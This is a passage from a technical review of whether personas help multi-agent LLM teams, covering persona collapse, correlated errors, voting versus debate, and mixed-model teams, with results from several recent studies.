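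Personas can also change how readily an agent chooses one option over another. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five medical models decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Emergency doctor and nurse personas improved accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases and reduced it by about 10 on routine ones. A model could produce this pattern just by calling more cases emergencies, without any better grasp of medicine. Adding adjectives to the personas did not reliably adjust this tendency. On one 72-billion-parameter model, a "cautious" emergency doctor sent more patients to emergency care than a "bold" one (72% against 69%), but on two other models the cautious doctor sent fewer.

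### Agents told to be more or less reflective

A builder who prompts one agent to be careful and another to be intuitive hopes they will think differently. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts can produce this difference. They gave 473 adults puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. One puzzle was to say how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. The researchers then gave agents personas modelled on these people, each with a stated level of reflection from 0 to 4, and ran seven simulations with four models.

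The agents described themselves as instructed. The assigned traits accounted for 74% to 96% of the variation in their answers to questionnaires about personality and enjoyment of hard thinking. But in four simulations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every agent solved every puzzle, even the agents assigned the lowest level of reflection. In the three simulations with other models, between 49% and 85% of agents got full marks on a given test, compared with under 10% of people.

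Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern. On an established puzzle test, its agents gave the tempting wrong answers about a third of the time, as often as people who hadn't seen the puzzles before, but the errors came from only half the agents. People's scores on one set of puzzles correlate only modestly with their scores on another (0.36), while in the simulations where agents' scores varied, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97. The level stated in the persona seems to have worked as a general instruction to get such puzzles right or wrong.

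When the researchers switched off the step in which Claude Sonnet 5 reasons before answering, its rate of tempting errors fell from 17.3% to 2.3% on a smaller panel of personas. People make these errors when they don't stop to think, but the model may have used its reasoning to work out what mistake its character would make. Among other recent models, the rate ranged from 36.2% for Claude Fable 5 to one in 2,400 answers for GPT-5.6 Sol.

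A team builder doesn't want human errors, so failing to imitate them isn't a fault in itself. The puzzles were also too easy for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to show whether a reflective persona improves on a plain prompt. But the results undermine the idea that describing an agent's temperament makes it reason accordingly. Personas also made little difference to judgements of probability in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 judged the likelihood of each conclusion 30 times, with a different persona each time, and gave almost the same number every time.

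### Persona collapse

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "persona collapse" for when a model is given many different personas but the resulting agents behave much alike. They wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation and politics, and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each persona. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

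Each set of 44 answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions, so a population is a cloud of points. Three measures describe the cloud:

- **Coverage** is the share of human variety that the agents reach. The researchers draw a sphere around each person's point, just large enough to take in a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the fraction of these spheres that contain at least one agent.
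- **Uniformity** is how evenly the agents spread out. Let *u* be the total distance from a sample of random locations to the nearest agent, and *w* the total distance from an equal sample of agents to their nearest fellow agent. The measure is *H* = *u* / (*u* + *w*). It is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 when agents sit in tight clumps with empty space between them.
- **Complexity** is the number of independent ways in which neighbouring agents differ. If points lie along a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours. If they fill a plane, it quadruples the number. The growth rate therefore gives an estimate of the number of dimensions.

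| Population | Coverage | *H* | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No single measure would be enough. Qwen3-4B covers most of the human range but varies in only half as many ways as people do. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, scores very well on the last two measures, but its answers are mostly unlike those of any real person. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on fictional characters, chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely improved coverage or complexity.

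Models that followed their personas closely tended to exaggerate them. In Qwen3-32B, agents assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. Prompts that assign opposite levels should produce a large gap, but one this large means that the agents within each group were nearly interchangeable.

Collapse also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most uniform model on personality, gave the most varied answers to moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer under every persona to 17 of the 131 dilemmas. The experiment included no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and a team of three doesn't need to resemble a national population. Still, the results show why counting personas, as Blau's index does, can badly overstate how much a team's members differ.

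### Whether a persona's effect carries over

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a persona's effect remains when the question, model or wording changes. They varied 57 persona attributes one at a time, such as high or low tolerance for risk, in seven families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each question asked for an opinion, decision or social judgement and offered two options, A and B.

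The researchers measured an attribute's effect as the change it makes to log(*p*(A)/*p*(B)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to each option. They compared each effect before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The simplest rule for how the effects change is that training multiplies them all by the same number. A richer rule allows a different multiplier for each attribute and type of task. The researchers fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. The richer rule predicted better in six of the seven families, but the improvement was small and passed the strictest statistical test in only two.

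So persona effects are somewhat regular from one question to the next, but the pattern mostly failed to transfer between models. Multipliers borrowed from another model, even after an overall adjustment for strength, predicted worse than a single common multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording the prompt also made the old pattern less predictive, and fresh measurements beat it in all six families tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often did no harm. These questions had no right answers, so the results concern an agent's leanings and not its accuracy, but they give a builder good reason to retest a persona after switching models or rewriting the prompt.

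### What to expect from one persona

The "cardiologist" in the aspirin team will probably write more like a specialist, say more about trials and risks, and be harder for a layperson to follow. It may mention a relevant fact that an agent without a persona would have left out. The persona is unlikely to add any knowledge about aspirin, and it may make the agent judge the claim less accurately, especially if the agent runs on a small model or the persona includes a long life story. The agent may also follow the rest of its instructions less closely.

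A builder who wants an agent to look for something in particular can ask for it directly. Basil and colleagues recommend working on task instructions before personas. An agent told only "you are a cardiologist" has to guess that it should do what "Check whether the article gives the absolute risk of bleeding" states explicitly. A persona that makes an agent slightly less accurate could still be useful in a team, but only if the agent then makes mistakes on different questions from its teammates.

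## Whether personas make agents' errors less alike

Suppose the sceptic, the advocate and the cardiologist each judge 80% of health claims correctly. If all three are wrong about the same claims, a majority vote is also right 80% of the time, so adding the second and third agents doesn't help. If no two are wrong about the same claim, the other two outvote every mistake and the team is always right. The vote's accuracy therefore depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes, as well as on how many mistakes each one makes. Personas could help by making the agents wrong about different claims.

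### How shared errors limit a vote

Unrelated errors give a result between these two extremes. If each of three agents is right with probability *p*, and one agent's error says nothing about another's, the majority is right with probability

*M*(*p*) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two agents can be right, and the second covers all three being right. With *p* = 0.80, the vote is right 89.6% of the time.

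Agents that share a model don't make unrelated errors. Let *q* be the share of questions each of two agents gets wrong, and *b* the share that both get wrong. The error correlation is then

*ρ* = (*b* − *q*²) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

If two agents are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 4%, and the correlation between their errors will be 0. If they are both wrong on about 15%, the correlation is 0.69, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about three times in four.

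A common summary of what this does to a team is the effective number of voters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

When errors are correlated, the number of wrong votes varies more from question to question, because either most of the team or hardly any of it tends to be wrong on a given question. The formula gives the number of independent agents whose share of wrong votes would vary by the same amount. Five agents with a correlation of 0.69 are equivalent to 1.33 independent agents. Adding more agents barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 1.45 here.

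The effective number describes the spread of the error count and doesn't determine how often the vote is right. Three agents with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.69 disagree on about 15% of questions. The team scores 85.0% if two of the three agents are right on every one of those questions, and 75.0%, worse than one agent alone, if only one is. The correlation is the same in both cases. A persona could therefore improve a vote without lowering the correlation, by moving one agent to the right answer on questions where the team splits, but it could just as well move an agent to a wrong one.

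### Measured correlations

*Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) measured the correlation directly. In its system, a model reads a description of a patient and invents five medical specialists suited to the case. Agents with those personas each list the likely diagnoses, then challenge one another's lists and vote on a final ranking. The test set has 570 cases with diagnoses supplied by doctors.

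The researchers compared pairs of agents that had the same persona with pairs that had different ones. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to the correlations they found.

| Model | Personas | Temperature | Pairs | Error correlation | 95% interval | Effective voters among five |
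|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | same | same | 7 | 0.690 | 0.645–0.737 | 1.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | same | different | 63 | 0.677 | 0.665–0.689 | 1.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | different | same | 18 | 0.648 | 0.633–0.662 | 1.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | different | different | 8 | 0.652 | 0.635–0.669 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-4 | same | same | 16 | 0.667 | 0.628–0.710 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-4 | different | same | 12 | 0.644 | 0.616–0.670 | 1.40 |

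In both models, correlations were slightly lower between agents with different personas than between agents with the same persona, by 0.042 for Qwen and 0.023 for Gemma. Because there were so few pairs, the intervals for same and different personas overlap in both models, so the true difference could be close to zero. The task also asked for lists of diagnoses, which can be partly right, so the correlations may not be the same when agents vote on a single answer.

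Some of the correlation between agents' errors arises because some cases are harder than others, not because the agents share a model. An obscure case is hard for almost any doctor or model, so even unrelated diagnosticians would tend to fail on the same cases. No choice of personas could therefore bring the correlation to zero on a test that mixes easy and hard cases.

Other evidence suggests that personas do little to make agents' first answers differ. When Ferreira and colleagues gave teams of small models more and more distinct personas, the agents did not disagree more often in the first round.

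Coburn and colleagues nevertheless credit much of their system's success to differences between the specialists. With Qwen-2.5-32B, the system found 60.7% of the doctors' diagnoses, compared with 53.1% for a single plain prompt and 53.7% for a vote over 35 samples. However, they report no such score for a team of five agents sharing one persona, so it is unknown how much the personas contributed to this gain. The agents also pooled their lists and had a final round for adding dangerous conditions they might have missed, and both steps favour a wider range of diagnoses. With GPT-5.4 nano, a newer model, the system found 60.8% of the doctors' diagnoses, up from 48.8%, but the share of its own suggestions that were correct fell from 42.8% to 35.7%. A pooled list can keep a good suggestion that only one agent made, whereas a vote on a single answer would usually discard it. A small difference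 between agents may therefore help more in diagnosis than on a multiple-choice test.

### What a small drop in correlation is worth

A simple model of three agents gives a sense of scale. Suppose that on a fraction *c* of questions the agents effectively share one draw, so all three are right or all three are wrong. On the rest, they err independently. The error correlation is then exactly *c*, and the team's accuracy is

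*cp* + (1 − *c*)*M*(*p*)

The table is an illustration that uses an invented accuracy of 80% and correlations close to those Coburn and colleagues found for Qwen.

| Agents | Accuracy of each | Error correlation | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same persona | 80.0% | 0.69 | 83.0% |
| Different personas, no loss of accuracy | 80.0% | 0.65 | 83.4% |
| Different personas, small loss | 79.6% | 0.65 | 83.0% |
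| Different personas, larger loss | 76.4% | 0.65 | 79.7% |
| Larger loss, much less alike | 76.4% | 0.31 | 83.0% |

Lowering the correlation between agents' errors from 0.69 to 0.65 raises the team's accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. If the personas lowered each agent's accuracy by more than about 0.4 points, the team would have done better without them.

Personas can easily lower accuracy by that much. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, even a minimal expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU by 3.6 points, the larger loss in the table. To offset that loss, personas would have to reduce the correlation to about 0.31, less than half of what Coburn and colleagues measured. Larger teams change these figures slightly. With an unlimited number of agents, the same drop in correlation would raise the team's accuracy by 0.8 points, and personas could lower each agent's accuracy by about 1.2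 points before the team became less accurate.

Conversely, a persona that makes an agent two points more accurate will help the team even if the agents' errors stay just as correlated. But the builder could then give the same persona to every agent, so diversity has little to do with the gain.

### Different personas, different models, or both

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) varied personas and models separately to distinguish their effects. They used three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) in teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 agents, and tested the teams on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, logic, common sense, science and medicine. The personas were short descriptions, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The table shows the best average accuracy each kind of team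 reached at any size, and the smallest team that matched sixteen plain agents by voting.

| Team | Best accuracy, voting | Best accuracy, debate | Agents needed to match 16 plain ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5% | 65.5% | 16 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% | 8 |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5% | 71.3% | 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% | 2 |

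Personas added about half a point when all the agents ran on the same model, while mixing models added six points. This comparison favors the mixed teams, though, because the two single-model rows are averages over the three models. A mixed team always includes the strongest model, while the averages count the weakest as much as the strongest.

The most favourable result for personas is in the last row, where adding them to teams that already mixed models gained another five or six points. It is hard to attribute this gain to personas making errors less alike, because that effect should help most when the agents are otherwise identical, and personas helped least there. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the best voting averages for what seem to be the same two kinds of mixed team as 73.6% and 81.1%, rather than 71.5% and 76.9%.

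The paper's main finding is that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. In the voting results, two agents that outscore sixteen must be more accurate individually or benefit from the rule for breaking ties. They can't do it by cancelling one another's errors, because two voters who disagree are tied, and if the program breaks ties at random, a team of two is right exactly as often as its members are on average.

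Yang, Qu and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' written answers were. They turned each answer, including its reasoning, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed how similar every pair of answers was. From those similarities they calculated *K*\*, roughly the number of independent directions in which a team's answers differ. It is 1 if all the answers are alike and equals the number of agents if the answers have nothing in common. These are the results for voting on ARC, a set of school science questions:

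| Team | *K*\* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| One model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, no personas | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas made the text more varied than mixing models did, but accuracy hardly changed. A cardiologist persona and a nurse persona may explain the same wrong answer in different words, and a text-based measure counts that as diversity. A builder who reads a persona team's transcripts could also mistake different wording for diversity.

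The researchers found that variety among the right answers predicted accuracy much better than variety overall. They conclude that teams benefit from reaching the right answer by several routes. Part of this relationship is probably built into the measure. *K*\* can't exceed the number of answers it is computed from, so it can go higher when more agents are right.

A smaller test on formal logic included two OpenAI models. With GPT-4.1 mini, diverse prompts raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 points in voting and 4.0 in debate. With GPT-5 mini, they raised it by about 40 points, but only because the plain teams scored between 0% and 6%. Random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, so the plain prompt probably caused a fault in how the model gave its answers or how the program read them.

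### Whether mixing models beats the best single model

Some researchers think a team should get its diversity from different models. In a 2025 paper that urged the field to stop overvaluing debate, Zhang and colleagues found that copies of one model often gained nothing from debating, and recommended mixing models instead. In a literature review, Ferreira and colleagues write that diversity among models has the most consistent support of any explanation for debate's gains.

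*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested the recommendation with teams of three agents drawn from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compared each mixed team with the worst and best single-model teams, using plain debate, adversarial debate, in which one agent argues against another, and debate in which each agent uses a different reasoning method.

| Questions | Form of debate | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
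|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Plain | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Text | Adversarial | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Text | Different methods | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Text and images | Plain | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Text and images | Adversarial | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Text and images | Different methods | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

The mixed team beat the best single-model team in only one of the six comparisons and tied it in another. It always did far better than the worst single-model team.

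Much of the dispute arises because each side compares mixed teams with a different baseline. Suppose three teams, each built from a different model, score 60%, 70% and 80%, and a team that mixes the models scores 78%. The mixed team is eight points better than the average and two points worse than the best. The six-point gain in the four-layer experiment is a gain over the average.

Yang, Qu and colleagues did compare mixed teams with the best single model on the formal logic test, and reported an advantage of up to 14.3 points. That figure compares teams of eight after debate, which had badly hurt two of the three single-model teams. The Llama agents with personas scored 52.4% by voting and only 35.7% after debating, and the Qwen agents fell from 50.0% to 38.1%. This left the Mistral team, the weakest of the three by voting, as the best single-model team with 38.9%. The comparison looks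 different when every team simply votes:

| Agents, all with personas | Best single-model team, voting | Mixed team, voting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 8 | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| 12 | 54.0% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 54.0% |

The mixed team scores higher at three sizes and lower at two. One question is worth about 0.8 points on this test, so the largest gap is five questions.

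Mixing models is still a reasonable choice for a builder who doesn't know which model is best for the job, since the mixed team usually comes close to the best one. But a builder who can test the models on a few hundred questions may do as well by using the one that scores best. A mixed team also doesn't need to debate. In Ferreira's experiments, mixed teams averaged 88.4% with debate and 89.4% when the same models voted on the same number of answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that debate sometimes lowered accuracy when strong models outnumbered weak ones.

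Different models can also share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two Llama models, one of them apparently built on the other, did so 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors. If that still holds for newer models, a team of the strongest ones may make less varied errors than a team of mediocre ones.

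This kind of agreement matters because wrong votes do less harm when they are scattered across several options. If three of seven agents answer correctly, they win the vote when the other four each pick a different wrong option, but lose when all four pick the same one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. With ten options per question, if errors were random, about 23% of the models would choose the most popular wrong answer. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. The answer key may be wrong on some of these questions, but where it is right, no vote among those models would have produced the correct answer.

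Discussion may not correct shared errors. Li, Duan and colleagues read 100 failed debates and judged that in 65% of them the agents had reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17%, the right answer had appeared but the final step failed to select it.

### Different settings, methods and evidence

Changing the temperature is the easiest way to vary agents, but it made little difference in Coburn's correlations (0.677 with different temperatures against 0.690 with the same one). Ferreira and colleagues also found that giving voting agents different temperatures didn't improve accuracy. A higher temperature makes a model's wording less predictable, but a model that gives a false claim a high probability will usually still produce it at any ordinary setting.

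Different reasoning methods can change more than the wording of agents' answers. In *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning Through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of one model different instructions for solving a problem. One worked step by step, another first stated the general principles involved, and the third wrote a Python program to compute the answer. Unlike a change of job title, this gives a concrete reason to expect different mistakes, because an arithmetic slip that spoils a written solution needn't affect a program.

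On 700 competition mathematics problems, a team of GPT-4o mini agents using different methods scored 71.1%, and a team whose agents all worked step by step scored 70.6%, a difference of four problems. Both teams did better than a vote over three step-by-step samples (68.6%), but each team's debate generated six answers, twice as many as the vote. A debate between personas arguing opposite sides scored 62.4%, below the 67.3% of a single step-by-step answer. That design also had a moderator and a judge, so the personas may not have caused the whole loss.

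The trade-off between accuracy and difference also applies to methods. On its own, GPT-4o mini scored 53.1% when it wrote programs, 14 points lower than when it worked step by step. The mixed team did well despite this weaker member. With Llama-3-70B, however, a team whose agents all wrote programs did slightly better than the mixed team (46.4% against 45.7%).

Li, Duan and colleagues later tested the same three methods on a wider range of text questions. With all five models they tried, the debate did worse on average than one step-by-step answer. With GPT-4o mini, the debate averaged 64.9% and the single answer 66.8%. On questions with images, a debate using three other methods had the highest average for every model. One of those methods has the agent first write a structured description of the image, and another breaks the question into smaller ones. Agents using these methods may notice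 different things in the same image, whereas a short text question has fewer details to miss.

A builder can also create variety by selection. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes starting the debate with a varied subset of the model's sampled answers, and reports better results without further training. This makes a rare right answer more likely to be present at the start. But it also hides how common each answer was, which a vote relies on, so the agents need another way to recognise the right one.

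Giving agents different evidence addresses the cause of shared errors most directly. If one agent in the aspirin team reads the report of a large trial and another reads a drug regulator's safety notice, their answers no longer depend only on what the model learned in training. Their errors can still coincide if both documents contain the same mistake, or if the model misreads both in the same way.

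In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), small committees of agents discussed 50 survey questions that asked for opinions on public issues and had no right answers. Mixing model families changed what the agents wrote, but in every kind of committee they switched to another option in only about 4% to 5% of turns. Because changing the models had little effect, the paper recommends giving agents different information, tools or environments, but it leaves testing this to future work.

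## Persona teams compared with plain teams on questions that have a right answer

Personas seem to help little when agents simply vote. They might help more when agents discuss their answers, because agents with different outlooks could correct one another in ways that plain copies don't. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by running debates with and without personas on their 23 open-weight models, in a study of more than 5,500 runs.

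### Three agents, with and without personas

The models came from eleven developers and ranged from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Each was tested on 100 arithmetic expressions, 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 100 MMLU questions and 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A fifth task was to write short biographies of 40 computer scientists, which other models checked against reference articles.

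In the basic version, three agents debated for three rounds, so the matched comparison is a vote over nine samples. The researchers drew the persona teams from fifty deliberately strange characters, including a Roman jurist who follows precedent, a pirate captain who thinks about risk and plunder, and an infant who hasn't learned to talk. The table gives average accuracy over the 23 models.

| Task | One agent | Persona debate | Plain debate | Vote over nine samples |
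|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.0% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 75.2% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 73.9% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average of these four | 80.4% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Plain debate gained 4.0 points over a single agent, while the persona team gained only 1.5, so adding personas removed more than half of the gain. A builder who compared the persona team only with a single agent would see an improvement and might credit the personas for it.

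The effect of personas varied a lot between models. On CommonsenseQA, the persona team scored lower than the plain team with 19 of the 23 models. On MMLU, it scored lower with nine, higher with nine and the same with five. The average loss on MMLU comes mainly from two older or weaker models. Two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, account for nearly half the total loss on GSM8K. Personas cut Ministral-3-8B's arithmetic score from 96% to 54% and raised Phi-4's from 66% to 93%. Swings this large probably reflect a change in how the model wrote out its answers.

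On the biographies, 51.8% of the persona teams' checkable claims were correct, compared with 55.6% for plain debate and 64.6% for nine biographies written independently. The loss from personas was clear when a Google model was the judge, but there was none when two OpenAI models were used instead.

### From near-identical personas to very different ones

The persona teams in the table were also the most varied that the researchers could assemble, so the loss has two possible causes. Very different characters may be unable to build on one another's arguments, or giving agents any persona may make the team worse. To tell which explanation is right, Ferreira and colleagues needed a measure of how different three personas are.

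They fed each description into the model and averaged its internal activity into a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow of length 1. The similarity of two personas is 1 if their arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a team of three, the similarities fill a three-by-three table *S*, with 1s on the diagonal. The team's diversity score is the determinant of *S*. If every pair has the same similarity *s*, the score is

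det(*S*) = (1 − *s*)²(1 + 2*s*)

The score is 1 when *s* = 0, 0.5 when *s* = 0.5, and only 0.028 when *s* = 0.9. The determinant is the square of the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the three arrows. If the arrows nearly coincide, the box is almost flat.

Fifty personas make 19,600 possible teams of three. The researchers scored all of them separately for each model and picked eleven, ranging from the lowest score to the highest. The near-identical teams with the lowest scores did worst, the opposite of what we would expect if difference itself disrupted debate. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with plain debate.

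| Task | Three near-identical personas | Three most different personas |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| MMLU | −4.2 points | −1.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 points | −4.4 points |

Ferreira and colleagues call the loss a "persona tax, not a diversity tax". On their account, a small model that has to stay in character has less capacity left for the question. Three similar characters, unlike three different ones, also push the team's answers in the same direction, which a vote can't correct.

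Accuracy stayed level or rose as the personas grew more different, which is good evidence against blaming diversity for lower accuracy. The proposed explanation for the rise is that different personas lead agents to make different errors. The support for this is weaker, because first-round disagreement should then have risen too, and it didn't.

### Other reasons the persona teams might have lost

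The persona agents all ran at a temperature of 1.0, while the plain debaters ran at temperatures from 0.5 to just under 1.0. The extra randomness could explain some of the accuracy that teams appear to lose when given personas. A test in the study suggests the effect is small, since varying the temperatures changed the average accuracy of a vote by at most 0.4 points. But temperature may matter more in a debate, where one agent's random mistake goes into the other agents' prompts. The comparison between near-identical and very different personas doesn't have this problem, because all of those agents ran at the same temperature.

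The more varied teams also had different characters from the near-identical ones, which tended to consist of characters who judge everything by a single measure. The fifty personas include a financier who cares only about return on investment and an auditor who treats every input as a budget item. Such characters might do badly on any team. A cleaner test would give all three agents the same persona, repeat this for every persona, and then mix those same personas.

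The choice of persona matters. The damage associated with individual personas varied over a range of 21 points, and the length of the description explained less than 9% of that variation. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that the damage is roughly the same whichever persona an agent adopts. It suggests that a builder could avoid much of the damage by choosing better personas.

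Some of the fifty personas seem likely to give wrong answers. One is a sceptic who always argues against the majority opinion. In a team that votes, an agent that follows this instruction will vote wrong whenever most of its teammates are right. The researchers had fifty other personas, which were milder and professional, but used them only for early calibration. Their results therefore provide little direct evidence about how a team of a cardiologist, a nurse and a statistician would perform.

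The statistics also make the findings look more general than they are. The researchers calculated significance by treating the 23 models as a sample of models, so the tests can show whether another small model would probably have the same loss on the same 100 questions, but not whether the loss would be as large on other questions. They repeated the plain and mixed-model debates on a second set of questions, but not the persona debates.

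### Whether abler models lose less

Personas lowered scores less in more capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between capability and the effect of personas. This may be partly a ceiling effect, because a model that gets nearly every question right under any prompt can't show much of a loss. On arithmetic, most of the paired scores were equal.

Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the study, scored higher with personas than with a vote over nine samples on MMLU (87% against 83%) and CommonsenseQA (91% against 89%). Ferreira and colleagues call this an anecdote, and the model's average scores support their caution. Across the four automatically scored tasks, the persona team averaged 93%, and plain debate and the vote each averaged 92%, a difference of four questions in 400.

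The study includes no Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The researchers chose small models partly because a frontier model makes so few mistakes on these tests that no team could improve on it much. If personas continue to do less harm as models become more capable, they should lower a frontier model's scores only slightly. But if a team scores the same with and without personas, the builder has no reason to write them.

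Harder questions would leave more room for a benefit. On GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, plain debate at first beat voting by 3.2 points. The researchers then found that a software error had limited how long eight of the models could reason. This hurt the independent samples most, because debaters can adopt a peer's answer when their own reasoning is cut off. With the limit corrected, a single agent scored 49.1%, debate 54.3% and voting 54.9%. Anyone who tests personas on frontier models will need to check for the same problem, since these models often reason at length.

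### Mixed models in the same study

Ferreira and colleagues also built 80 teams of three different models without personas. Mixing models didn't cause a loss like the one from personas, which fits the idea that agents work best in their normal manner. But debating didn't help these teams either. Voting beat debate by about one point (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61), and by nearly the same amount on the second set of questions. Giving the stronger models' votes more weight increased the lead to 1.35 points.

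When the majority was wrong in the first round, mixed teams corrected it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams running on one model. But collecting more independent answers, without any discussion, corrected at least as many of these errors, so the corrections in the transcripts don't prove that different agents catch one another's mistakes.

Members' strength mattered far more than their variety. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three middling ones 87.0% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. Debate did beat voting by 2.8 points on MMLU in teams of five that used four models, the weakest of them twice, but with so many combinations of team and task, one or two such results would turn up by chance.

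### Teams with demographic personas

To make a team resemble the public, builders may give agents demographic traits instead of a way of thinking. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) tested such personas in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each persona combined a gender, an age group, an ethnicity (White, Black or Asian) and white-collar or blue-collar work, for 48 possible combinations.

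The agents worked in either flat or hierarchical teams. A flat team had three, five or seven agents, who discussed a question and voted. In a hierarchical team, a leader gave each subordinate an instruction, read the replies and decided alone. Some hierarchical teams also had a layer of managers between the leader and the subordinates. The tasks were CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning), Social IQa (questions about people's motives and reactions) and a test of recognising veiled hate speech.

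Personas lowered accuracy by an average of 1.35 points in flat teams and 0.3 points in hierarchical ones. Team structure made a bigger difference, with plain flat teams scoring 5.26 points higher than plain hierarchical teams. The personas may have lowered accuracy before any teamwork began, because a single agent given all four attributes lost 0.91 points on average.

Personas lowered the accuracy of flat teams of every size on CommonsenseQA, but raised it for flat teams of five and seven on StrategyQA. On CommonsenseQA, the more diverse flat persona teams did somewhat better than the less diverse ones. Ferreira and colleagues used completely different personas on the same test and also found that personas lowered accuracy, but less so when they differed more. The two studies together support Ferreira and colleagues' interpretation better than either does alone.

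The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Muralidharan and colleagues report an effect size of −0.21 for flat teams, a loss of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but elsewhere they put it between −0.56 and −0.84. For teams of three after two rounds on StrategyQA, one table shows a significant loss and another a small gain. For hierarchical teams on the same task, whatever the number of rounds, one table shows losses and another shows gains for both kinds of hierarchy. One table also marks a test statistic of −0.25 as significant, though it is too small to be. The average loss in flat teams is plausible given the other evidence, but the gains for particular combinations of task and structure need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

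The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the conversations. It rated flat teams with personas higher than plain flat teams on understanding, collaboration, reasoning and clarity, and reported more confidence in their final answers, even though those answers were less often right. Its ratings agreed only moderately with human readers' ratings (a correlation of 0.42). Still, a developer who judges a persona team by how well its discussion reads could also overestimate its accuracy.

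### Why debate may not raise expected accuracy

Plain debate repeatedly fails to beat a vote, and *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. It models an agent as a bag of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. When it reads the team's answers, it adds a ball of the matching colour for each one.

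Suppose an agent's bag holds *A* balls, and a share *p* of them have the colour of the right answer. It reads *n* answers, including its own, from agents that are each right with the same probability *p*. On average, *np* of those answers are right, so the expected share of right-coloured balls after the round is

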